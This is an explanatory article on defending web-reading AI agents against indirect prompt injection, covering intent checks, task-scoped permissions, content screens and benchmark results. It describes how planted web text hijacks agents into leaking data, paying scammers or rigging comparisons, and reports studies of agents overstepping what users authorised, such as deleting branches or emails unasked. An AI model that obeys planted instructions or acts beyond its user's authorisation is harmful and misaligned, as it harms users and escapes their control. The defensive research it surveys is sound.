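# Intent Checks and Web-Access Limits as Defences Against Prompt Injection in AI Agents

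## How a web page can hijack an agent, and where it can be stopped

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the agent follows them as though they came from the user. No known training method makes a model immune, so developers also build defences around the model. Two kinds of these defences are directly relevant to agents that read the web. Intent checks test whether an instruction or action serves what the user asked for. Web-access limits restrict which sites the agent may fetch, read or act on.

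People first used prompt injection by typing instructions directly into chatbots. In 2022 Riley Goodside showed that a typed message could make the language model GPT-3 disregard its developer's instructions. Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues named the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In an indirect attack, the attacker plants text where the model will read it instead of sending the model a message. The victim is a user who wanted a summary or a booking and usually never sees the planted text.

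### One task, step by step

Suppose a user gives an agent access to a calendar and a mailbox, and asks it to compare three hotels and book one for under 150 euros. The software around the model places this request in the model's input, next to the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model writes a plan and then a tool call, which specifies one action and its arguments. The first call looks up the travel dates in the calendar. The software runs the call and appends the result to the input. The model then processes the whole input again and writes the next call, which fetches the first hotel's page. The loop continues through the other two hotels, the comparison and the booking.

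One hotel's page includes a guest review that contains planted instructions. Everything is working normally when the agent fetches that page. The agent has a good reason to read the reviews, and they arrive the same way as every other result.

A web page can hijack an agent because the model receives instructions and web content in the same input. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's guidance for people who build browser agents, describes this input as "a single sequence of tokens", tokens being the word fragments a model processes. A conventional program can send a database its commands and its data through separate channels, so that a customer's name never runs as a command, but a language model has only one channel. Developers put markers around the user's message and around tool results, and they train models to give the user more weight. However, the markers are tokens too, and the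 model has only a learned tendency to follow them, which a well-written passage can overcome.

In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reviewed a framework by Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive, which calls on developers to separate trusted commands from untrusted content. Willison objected that unambiguous separation is impossible and that the advice implies a solution nobody has. The framework later concedes that current models provide no "rigorous separation" between the parts of a prompt. It adds that the agent's loop increases the risk, because every cycle gives planted text another chance to redirect the plan. An agent with long-term memory can also store a planted instruction as a fact and act on it during a later, unrelated task.

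Better models have changed prompt injection attacks without ending them. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early injections could be blunt commands, but the most effective ones now resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. OpenAI gives the example of an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that was disguised as routine office correspondence and worked in half of the trials with one particular user request. A hotel review written this way would look like practical information about the stay. Gavish (2026) concludes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

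### What an attacker needs

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from older software security, to work out which combinations of source and sink are dangerous. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the agent. A sink is a capability that does harm in the wrong circumstances, such as sending a message, following a link or making a payment. An attack needs a source, a sink and a path between them. For the hotel agent, the source is the review, and the sinks include the mailbox and the booking tool. The browser is also a sink, because requesting a web address sends that address to whoever runs the server.

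In June 2025, Simon Willison used the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that expose an agent to one kind of attack, data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The hotel agent meets all three, and removing any one would prevent the theft. Without the mailbox and calendar there is little to steal, without the reviews the attacker cannot give the agent instructions, and without an outside channel the agent cannot send the data out. Theft is a sensible first concern because OpenAI reports that attacks on ChatGPT most often try to move secret information from a conversation to a third party.

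The trifecta does not cover every harm, though. An attacker might plant the review only to get that hotel booked, which requires no private data and no channel except the booking the user asked for. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a nearly identical attack, in which a hotel listing makes the agent always recommend that hotel, and notes that it would work even if the parts of the agent were strictly isolated from each other. A price limit would stop a 400-euro booking, but not a 140-euro booking at a bad hotel that the agent chose because of the planted review.

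### Where a defence can act

Defences can intervene at four points in the loop. Before the agent reads the page, a content screen can search it for planted instructions, or an allowlist can keep the agent off the site. While the model interprets the page, a defence can label the reviews as data or try to identify which instructions the model is about to follow. Before the agent acts, an action checker can compare the proposed tool call with the request, a fixed rule can enforce the 150-euro limit, or the software can ask the user. At the network, a filter can refuse a connection to an address unrelated to hotels, regardless of the model's output.

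A defence's position determines which harms it can catch. A network filter stops the stolen calendar from leaving but cannot detect a rigged comparison. A content screen could in principle catch both, but it has to recognise deception in ordinary prose, sometimes without the necessary context, and OpenAI considers that as hard as detecting a lie. An action checker falls between the two. During a hotel booking, it can easily flag an email to a stranger as unrelated to the task, but a booking at the wrong hotel looks just like the task itself.

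Chrome for Developers recommends measures at several of these points and classes them as deterministic, which apply the same rule every time, or probabilistic, which rely on a model's judgement. The same distinction appears throughout the field. Willison trusts fixed rules more and struggles to see what a defence without guarantees adds. Díaz, Kern and Olive argue that fixed rules handle context and novel threats badly, and they want both kinds of defence. The hotel task offers some support for each position, since "under 150 euros" can be written as a one-line rule but "compare" can't be written as a rule.

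### Measuring whether a defence works

Four measures recur in the evidence, and mixing them up is an easy way to overrate a defence.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, divided by all attack attempts |
| False positive rate | Harmless items the defence blocks, divided by all harmless items |
| Miss rate | Harmful items the defence lets through, divided by all harmful items |
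| Utility | Legitimate tasks the agent completes with the defence on, divided by all legitimate tasks |

An agent's attack success rate depends on both the detector's miss rate and how often the model obeys the injections that get through. If a detector misses 10% of injections and the model obeys one in five of those, the attack success rate is 2%. This calculation can underestimate the rate, because the injections that get past a detector may well be the more persuasive ones. False positives also add up over a long task. A checker that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless tool calls interferes at least once in about 18% of 20-call tasks, if the errors are independent. Whether utility falls by as much depends on whether the agent can find another way to finish.

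Most comparisons between defences use shared benchmarks. AgentDojo, built by Debenedetti and colleagues, simulates four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. It pairs every task with every goal in the same environment, which gives 629 attack cases: 240 for the workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for banking. In the travel environment, for example, one user task is to reserve the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and one attacker goal is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris.

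Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the simulated world afterwards and checking whether an email went out or money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge. They report utility both with and without attacks. Utility under attack counts only cases in which the agent finishes the user's task with no malicious side effects.

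A low attack success rate can be misleading. One travel goal combined the expensive Paris booking with emailing out the user's personal information. It scored 0% against GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but the agent often carried out one half of it, and leaking the data would harm the user even without the booking. Weak models can also look safe because they fail at the attacker's task as they do at other tasks. For this reason, more capable models tended to be easier to hijack in the 2024 tests. The scores are also out of date, as no model then solved more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack.

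Researchers still use the benchmark, although those models are now out of date. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on all four suites. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 pairs of tasks and attacks, so results from different years may come from different sets of cases.

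Mind2Web's tasks come from real websites, so they include the menus, forms and advertisements missing from AgentDojo's simulated tool results. The version that researchers use with injected attacks has 440 tasks. Mind2Web is the better test of whether a defence works on real web pages, while AgentDojo is better for testing whether an attack on a mailbox or bank account runs to completion.

### Injections on live websites

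Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from attacks that researchers wrote themselves. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino looked for attacks written by other people. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 telltale phrases, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. Their manual and semi-automated review confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as instructions meant for a machine. The rest were tutorials, articles and other innocent text.

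Most of what they found is a nuisance. About 8,900 instances are meant to disrupt automated readers, typically by making them produce garbage. About 4,100 are meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, 3,100 to expose bots, and 1,500 to promote a product, a source or a job candidate, much like the rigged hotel comparison. Only 13 are meant to extract data. Around 87% are invisible to a human visitor, and 54 templates account for 95% of the total.

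Planted reviews are rare in this collection. User contributions such as comments make up 1.4% of the instances, and site operators put most of the others on their own pages. This only slightly reduces the concern about the hotel agent, because the archive underrepresents pages behind a login, a phrase search misses subtle or non-English wording, and a site can show an injection to agents while serving the archive's crawler a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound.

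This rarity also makes injections hard to screen for. The Common Crawl part of the study works out at roughly eight affected pages per million. On a million pages picked at random, a screen with a false positive rate of 1% would raise about 10,000 false alarms and at best eight true ones. The real ratio should be better, because agents do not visit pages at random and attackers will choose pages that agents are likely to visit. But *AI threats in the wild* (2026), by Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande of Google, reports the same problem in a search of Common Crawl for injections. Most of the simple matches came from harmless pages, many of them research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

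Google's researchers, too, found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI away. The few malicious cases were mostly unsophisticated, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported more harmful aims in its own detections. The most common apparent aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction, at 14.2%. Unit 42 also reported a scam page with text meant to get its advertisement past an AI reviewer, though it knew of no confirmed success against such a system in use. The two collections also differ on concealment, with 37.8% of the injections in Unit 42's data in plain view. A security company's detections and a public archive are different samples, and neither shows what a typical agent encounters.

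An injection found on a web page may not work. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found on 13 models, in four page formats, asking the models to summarise the page each time (5,200 runs in all). When given plain text, the models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs, and small models did so in 8%. When the page's HTML code was left intact, the overall rate fell to 1.1%, probably because the code shows that the text is hidden. That rate is low partly because long inputs overwhelmed the models, and a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection and still followed it. None of the models had tools, so the experiment measured only the first half of an attack, from the page to the model, and not the sink, where an agent would use a tool to carry out the instruction.

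Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports a small test of the second half. The security company found a live scam that presents a payment as a routine step in a programming task. It built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, then tested it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four made the payment. The agent had no spending limit and its prompt stressed its independence, so this is close to a worst case for the surrounding software. On a second site, which impersonated a cryptocurrency service, no model accepted the fake when it could compare it with the genuine site. Without the genuine site, one model accepted the fake in each of two other set-ups.

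Whether an agent follows injected instructions can depend as much on the user's wording as on the model. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026), who works for the security company Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million page responses. Headers are technical lines that a server sends before a page and that browsers never display. Thirty sites had injection attempts in their headers, 22 of them pranks. Andrews then placed test instructions in headers and gave three Claude models everyday tasks that exposed them to the text. By default, the models did not act on the instructions. When the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in seven of nine runs.

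## Setting out what the user has authorised

Claude models obeyed the instructions in Andrews's HTTP headers after their users had told them to follow the site's directions. Whether the models were hijacked or simply obeying their users depends on what the users had authorised. An intent check has to determine whether the user authorised each action, so it needs a standard to compare the action with.

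Developers have to set that standard before the agent reads any untrusted content. If the software worked out the limits of the hotel task after the agent had read the reviews, a planted review could influence those limits, and the check might then approve what the attacker wanted. At the start of the task, the model's input contains only the user's request, the developer's instructions and the list of tools. An attacker can tamper only with the list of tools, by supplying a tool with a misleading description.

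### Authorised actions and merely helpful ones

What the user has authorised differs from both what they said and what would help them. A request to book a hotel authorises steps the user never mentions, such as loading a page, but not everything that would help, such as cancelling a meeting that clashes with the trip.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Deleting them would have tidied the project, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion was irreversible. Anthropic's strict rule for such cases is that whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise.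 Under this rule, a user who asks "can we fix this?" has not authorised any changes.

The rule can be hard to apply. Anthropic's action checker let through 17% of the 52 real cases of agents overstepping on which it was tested. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action. Agents have similar trouble judging their own permissions. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) gives an agent two versions of each task, one with authorisation and one without. The best of 11 configurations, running GPT-6.2 Astra, handled both versions correctly in 59.8% of pairs.

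A vague booking request is harder still. "Sort out a hotel for my trip" clearly authorises a search and may or may not authorise a payment. It doesn't cover booking a non-refundable room, which might be cheaper, or sending the hotel a passport scan, which might speed up check-in. On Anthropic's strict reading, the agent should search, propose a hotel and stop. Many users would find that annoying because they wanted the agent to make the booking.

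Even "under 150 euros" leaves open whether the limit applies to one night or the whole stay. A limit also does not authorise every payment below it. In *Beyond OAuth* (2026), Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out that a $500 spending cap does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said to pay $100. Likewise, the hotel agent has no authority to pay 149 euros for a room advertised at 120.

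An agent can overstep its authorisation without an attacker and without doing any damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which emails could be archived or deleted. The agent deletes some promotional emails before answering. The paper's 286 tasks, built from 44 documented cases, each specify the instruction, what counts as finishing and which actions are unauthorised. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents overstepped in 19.2%. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, they did so more often under the ordinary pressures of a job (23.5%) than under injected instructions (17.6%). A written standard for what the user has authorised is therefore useful even without an attacker.

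Users seldom write down what they have authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that they rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. The paper also warns benchmark designers against putting the permitted scope in the prompt, because the agent then only has to match its actions against the text, and the benchmark no longer tests inference. A defence, however, needs a written scope to check actions against.

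### When following found instructions is the task

A user who says "Do the to-do items in this email" is asking the agent to follow instructions in untrusted content. A rule against following instructions in emails would make the agent refuse the task, while a rule that allowed any instruction in this email would let whoever wrote it control the agent. A planted item can also look just like a genuine one.

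The most sensible reading of the user's request is narrower than "do whatever the email says". If a colleague has sent a list about an upcoming meeting, the user has probably authorised replies and calendar entries, but not payments. The request doesn't state that limit, so either the user has to add it or the software has to ask.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. A fully specified request gives the action and its details, such as changing an address to a stated one. A parameter-open request names the action but leaves details to a file, such as paying a bill whose amount and payee are in the document. An action-open request, such as doing everything on an online to-do list, leaves the action itself to the content. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases,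 compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two types. That model is old and the absolute rates would be lower today, but the reason for the gap still applies.

Content screens do not reliably stop injections when the user has asked the agent to do what the content says. In these "action-open" cases, an injection can pass as ordinary data, so a screen that looks for commands can miss it. Ma and colleagues had a second model refine the injections over six rounds, then tested them on GPT-4o-mini behind a screen called PIGuard. The attacks succeeded in 54.2% of action-open cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones.

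Three defences that restrict the agent's actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the rate at or below 11% for every type of task. For many action-open requests, Progent and DRIFT permit only read-only tools. This usually blocks a planted payment, but it would also block a genuine one on the same list. DRIFT lowered utility by 18 points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7.

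*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a policy to suit the task. The software can refuse all instructions from outside, or ask the user about each one. To interrupt the user less, the agent can predict, before opening a source, whether that source should contain instructions. An installation guide should contain them but a hotel review should not, so the software would reject any instruction in the review. The prediction does not help with the to-do email, which is supposed to contain instructions. For such cases, the paper suggests having a separate model review each proposed addition to the agent's task list without seeing the email's text.

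Few defences handle this kind of work so far. For *AgentDyn*, Li and Wen (2026) wrote 60 open-ended tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, along with 560 injection cases. Almost all of the ten defences they tested were either insecure or blocked too much legitimate work.

### Granting tools task by task

OAuth is a common system for delegating access to online services. The user grants an application a scope, such as permission to make transfers. An authorisation server then issues a token that lets the application use that scope, but the server receives no information about what the user wanted done.

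El Helou, Ryder and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*, add the task to this decision. Software around the agent records its messages. When the agent first requests a tool, one model call condenses the conversation into a short description of the user's task. The authorisation server then uses a model to check whether the tool suits the task, based on that description and the tool's name and description. The server grants scopes only for tools that pass. Separate fixed checks catch tampering, such as an application swapping one tool for another after the agent's model has chosen.

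They tested the matching on three synthetic datasets. The first, ASTRA, pairs 935 single requests with relevant or irrelevant tools from business software. The second has 3,242 conversations, many with distractions. In one conversation, a user wants to remove a link between two bug reports and mentions the number of an unrelated web page in passing. The irrelevant tool call fetches that page's comments. The third has 1,870 simulated conversations, and in the irrelevant cases the assistant has secret instructions to use the wrong tool while appearing helpful. The results below are ranges across four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The last two rows cover only conversations of more than one turn.

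| Dataset | Irrelevant calls permitted (miss rate) | Relevant calls blocked (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 2–8% | 0–2% |
| Conversations with distractions | 2–12% | 0–4% |
| Simulated conversations, some with a deceptive assistant | 10–20% | 1–7% |

El Helou and colleagues label the middle column "false positives", because a positive answer from their matcher means permission. They conclude that the method is not yet enough on its own for long, high-stakes tasks.

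For the hotel agent, the main weakness is that the matcher does not receive a tool call's arguments, so it would approve the booking tool for a 400-euro room as readily as for a 140-euro one. It also evaluates each tool separately, so it might refuse the calendar, which looks irrelevant to comparing hotels even though the agent needs it for the dates. The experiments stop at the first tool call, before the agent could have read a planted review. In the full design, the model that summarises the task may read earlier tool results, so the review could influence the standard.

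PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, checks the arguments of each call directly. Each service receives the user's signed request and computes from it what call to expect. If the request is to pay a quarter of a credit card balance and the card company certifies a balance of $1,200, the bank accepts a payment of $300 and refers one of $301 to the user. In their test, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and stopped all 634 altered calls. However, the request must be unambiguous, because PAuth can't compute a value in advance if it depends on a model's judgement. It could compute "the cheapest of the three", for example, but would need the user's approval for "the best of the three".

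### Enforcing rules at every tool call

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) records the agent's permissions and enforces them with ordinary code. Before the agent uses any tool, a model turns the user's request into lists of permitted and forbidden network addresses, files and commands. The user can edit these lists before confirming them. Neither the model nor the user can override the operator's baseline rules, such as a ban on reading stored credentials.

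The code then compares every tool call with the lists. It blocks the call if any part matches a forbidden entry and allows it if every part matches a permitted one. Any other call waits for the user's approval. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a user wants a summary of three blog posts saved to a reports folder. The rules permit the blog's address, that folder and the tools for fetching, reading and writing. When a planted instruction in one post leads the agent to propose a command that would read credentials, the code blocks it both because the task rules forbid running commands and because the baseline forbids opening the credentials folder.

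ClawGuard covers three channels of attack: web pages and local files, tools supplied through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and skill files. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside services, and an attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description. Skill files are packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do. A model inspects each skill before the agent first uses it.

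ClawGuard helped most against attacks through tools and skills. Averaged over five models, it raised the share of attacks prevented from 56.7% to 86.7% on a benchmark of skill attacks, and from 62.1% to 89.5% and from 75.9% to 94.2% on two benchmarks of MCP attacks. There was little room for improvement on the web and file benchmarks, where the undefended models already prevented at least 92.8% of attacks, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 prevented all of them. With ClawGuard, attacks succeeded on only one of the web and file benchmarks, at a rate of 0.92% for one model and 0.18% for another. The attacks were not optimised against ClawGuard, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would stop a determined attacker.

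They also come from the strictest setting, in which the software refused every request for approval. Under that policy, the agents kept 87.4% of their original utility overall and 78.5% on web tasks. With up to three approvals per task, the figures rose to 95.1% and 91.7%. The high security and high utility results therefore come from different settings. In practice, a user would decide on those approvals and might approve an attacker's request.

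In some of the remaining failures, the agent took no forbidden action. A skill file would present biased scoring criteria as company policy, and the agent would produce a distorted evaluation using only permitted tools. The rigged hotel comparison works the same way.

### Permissions for the hotel task

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) includes a prompt that has a model work out from a request which tools to allow, what limits to put on their arguments, which sites to trust and the minimum personal data to release. For the request to compare three hotels and book one for under 150 euros, assuming that limit covers the whole stay, the result might look like this:

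| | Suitable | Too wide | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read the calendar, fetch pages, make one booking | Send email as well | Fetch pages and book, with no calendar |
| Sites | The three hotels' sites and their booking services | Any site | The three hotels' own sites only |
| Data | Travel dates, guest's name and contact details | The whole calendar and mailbox | Travel dates only |
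| Spending limit | One payment of the quoted total, under 150 euros | Any number of payments under 150 euros | The first price shown, with no allowance for tax |
| Recipients | The chosen hotel or its booking service | Anyone the booking tool can pay | One hotel, named before the comparison |

The user gave the agent access to a mailbox, but this task does not need it, so the suitable settings leave it out. The other wide settings carry less obvious risks. Limiting the size of each payment but not the number of payments would allow three bookings at 140 euros each, and permission to visit any site would let the agent send the travel dates to an attacker's server inside a web address.

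Narrow settings make the agent fail at legitimate tasks. Without access to the user's calendar, an agent booking a hotel has to guess the dates. If the hotel takes payment through another company's site and the settings block that site, the agent can't complete the booking. Each failure also gives the user a reason to turn the restrictions off.

A single rule can be both too strict and too loose. Xiang and colleagues discuss a rule from CaMeL, a defence that fixes the agent's plan in advance. Roughly, the rule allows a transfer only if the user supplied the recipient. It blocks "pay the bill from this sender" when the payee's details are in the invoice. But if the user says to pay Joe back for some flowers, the agent may look up the price online, and the rule doesn't stop a planted price from inflating the payment. For the hotel, the recipient and the amount both come from web pages, so each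 needs its own limit.

### Needs that nobody can foresee

The difficulty is that someone has to fill in the table before the task begins. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that a conventional program has a developer who can write its access rules, whereas an agent can attempt almost anything and has only a user, who may know nothing about security. Even an expert could not always fill in the table in advance. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find out why a service keeps crashing. Nobody knows which other files the agent must open or change until it has read the error log.

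In ClawGuard's results, agents with rules written at the start and no later approvals lost about a fifth of their utility on web tasks, but only about a twentieth on a set of coding tasks. The objection is therefore serious for web agents, though most of their work did fit within the initial rules. Older benchmarks understate the problem. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or permissions, by the count that Xiang and colleagues cite.

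One reply is to grant permissions in stages. The hotel agent could start with permission to read the calendar and the hotels' pages, and receive permission to book only after it has compared the hotels. The second grant can then name the hotel and the price. By that point the agent has read the reviews, which may contain injected instructions, so a fixed rule should check the price against the original limit, and the user may want to confirm the hotel.

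The other reply is to let the agent request wider permissions when it gets stuck. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. This is a correlation, and their simulated user always refused improper requests, while a busy person might approve some. Still, it suggests that agents are less likely to overstep if they ask the user than if they guess.

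An attacker would also try to provoke requests to widen permissions. If a planted review sends the agent to a fake payment site, the agent will ask to add that site and give much the same reason as it would for a real one. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for giving unfiltered tool results to the model that updates its permissions, since an attacker can then address that model directly. They would show the reviewing model only a structured description of the proposed change, and leave ambiguous cases to a person. This keeps the attacker's arguments away from the reviewer, but the reviewer still has to decide whether an unfamiliar payment site belongs to the hotel.

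A person can judge a request more easily when it is specific. When a PAuth task refers to an email address stored in a file, the agent can look up the address, insert it into the task in highlighted text and ask the user to confirm the revised task. The hotel agent could likewise ask to pay 120 euros to a named hotel through a named site, which is much easier to check than a request for permission to make payments.

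## Screening pages for planted instructions

Permissions set at the start of a task limit where the hotel agent can go and what it can spend, but they don't filter the text on the pages it is allowed to visit. The agent needs access to the hotel's site, which contains the review with the planted instructions. A content screen checks such text for injections before or while the agent reads it.

### What a screen reads and looks for

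The simplest screens search for phrases typical of injections. The baseline in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, uses 26 detectors written as regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. Such screens are fast and need little computation, but they miss injections with unfamiliar wording and flag articles that only quote an injection.

Many of the screens that developers can download are small classifiers. Their makers train a language model, typically with a few hundred million parameters, on texts labelled as injected or harmless. The classifier scores each new text between 0 and 1, and the software flags any text that scores above a threshold, often 0.5. A lower threshold catches more injections but raises more false alarms. These classifiers also accept only short inputs. The ones that Liu (2026) tested in *Passing the Test You Trained On* have limits of 512 to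 2,048 tokens, and most cut off anything longer. Part of a long web page can therefore go unscreened unless the software splits the page up.

A general-purpose language model can do the same job without special training if the developer's prompt explains what to look for. It costs more per page, but it can also check for text that would steer the agent away from the user's request.

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, object that trained detectors need retraining for each new style of attack. Their method selects text relevant to the user's question instead of trying to recognise attacks. It should remove a stray command about passwords from a page of hotel reviews, but it is less likely to remove a planted review of the hotel, because that is the sort of text the user wanted the agent to read.

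A screen also has to read the page in the same form as the agent. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web are in parts of a response that browsers don't display, such as headers, comments and metadata. An agent reads these if it receives the raw code, but not if it receives only the visible text. If the agent works from screenshots, screening has to cover images too. Anthropic says the classifiers in its Chrome extension look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons or forms.

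### Deleting, blocking or warning

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf language model to check each tool result for an injected prompt. If the model finds one, it copies out the passage so that software can delete it from the page. The copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the software searches for the same words in the same order, allows any characters between them, and removes the match. The agent then continues its task with the rest of the page. In the hotel example, it would continue the comparison without the planted review.

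The checking model can be the same one that runs the agent. GPT-4.1 was easy to hijack as an undefended agent, but as a checker it missed injections or flagged clean text in fewer than 1% of AgentDojo's tool results. Presumably it is easier to find an injection when that is the whole task. Weak models can't do it reliably. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injections until Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. It then missed 16%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11%. The smallest model they tried, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean results. When they let it reason first, it missed 76% of the contaminated ones.

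*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a classifier that checks every page the agent sees for planted instructions. To save time, it runs while the planning model, which chooses the agent's next action, processes the same page. The planning model may therefore read an injection before the classifier has finished, but if the classifier detects one, Chrome stops the agent from acting on that content. The classifier supplements Chrome's older scanning for scams aimed at people.

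Anthropic's probe for its coding agent, Claude Code, scans files, web pages, command output and other tool results before the agent receives them. If the probe flags any content, the agent still receives it, with a note to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for. A separate action checker, which never receives the tool results, then checks what the agent tries to do.

The three designs differ most when the screen is wrong. Suppose a user asks the agent to complete the to-do list in a colleague's email, and the screen mistakes the list for an injection. PromptArmor would delete the list, and the agent might report that there was nothing to do. A block would stop the work. With a warning, the agent would still see the list and could work out from the user's request that the user wanted these instructions followed. However, the agent may also ignore a warning when the injection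 is real.

### Rare injections and frequent false alarms

In an example with invented figures, agents read 100,000 pages, 10 of which carry injections. A screen with 90% recall catches 9 of the 10. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless pages, so fewer than 1% of the pages it flags carry injections. To raise that share to half, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless page in 11,000.

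If the agents read those pages 20 per task, about 900 of the 5,000 tasks will include at least one false alarm. A screen that stopped the task at every alarm would block about 900 legitimate tasks to prevent at most nine attacks, and few users would leave it switched on. The developer could raise the threshold until false alarms became rare, but the screen would then miss more injections.

The same error rate is tolerable if the screen adds a warning instead of blocking the page. The agent reads 1,000 harmless pages with unnecessary suspicion but usually still finishes the task. It also doesn't tire of false alarms as a person would, because each task starts with a fresh input. The drawback is that all ten injections reach the agent, nine of them with a warning. Blocking makes more sense when a flag stops only a risky action, such as a payment, and the user can easily override the block.

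In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated the same effect for a detector they had trained, which flagged only about 1% of ordinary harmless inputs. If one input in ten contained an injection, 89% of the detector's alarms would be correct. If one in a thousand did, which is still ten times the rate in the invented example, 7% would be correct.

Checking each alarm a second time helps filter out false ones. When Google searched the web for injections, it started with simple patterns, then had its Gemini model judge whether the suspicious text looked out of place in the document, and finally had people review the results. A live agent can't wait for a person, but it can use a slower model to recheck whatever a fast screen flags. In the invented example, a second screen with the same error rates would leave about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones if the two screens made their mistakes independently.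 They probably wouldn't, since a security article that quotes an injection is likely to confuse both.

### Independent tests

Liu's test, published in October 2026, covers 15 detectors that developers can download, some after accepting a licence. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 tasks without running a language model to produce 339 tool results known to be harmless. Liu then repeated the calls with attacks planted in the environment to produce the injected versions. Liu did the same with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline, and also used BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and programming answers.

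The table's two false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold. For the other three columns, Liu set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of that benchmark's harmless items.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
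| Wolf Defender | 1% | 3% | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 1% | 2% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prismor | 7% | 18% | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| PIGuard | 30% | 60% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 10% | 1% |

A developer who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which catches almost nothing on AgentDojo at this threshold. At its default threshold, PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a tool result that only confirmed a password change. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs and on most of the attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, though the latter appeared as short prompts and not inside tool results. This didn't help, as PIGuard caught 52% of those attacks and 56% of the ones it hadn't been trained on. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on tool results with planted instructions, did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched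 its agent-related training data and found no copies of the benchmarks' attacks.

A detector's false alarms were more predictable than its catches. Detectors that often flagged harmless tool results on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too, but false alarms on ordinary prose were a poor predictor of false alarms on tool results. Anyone building an agent can therefore learn a lot about how often a detector will raise false alarms by running it on that agent's own harmless tool results before launch.

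Removing the markup from software documentation cut PIGuard's false positive rate on it from 25% to 6%. Real web pages contain far more markup than the simulated results in either agent benchmark, so the false positive rates in the table may not carry over to them. Liu also did not tailor the attacks to each detector, so the detection rates are upper limits on what the detectors would achieve against a determined attacker.

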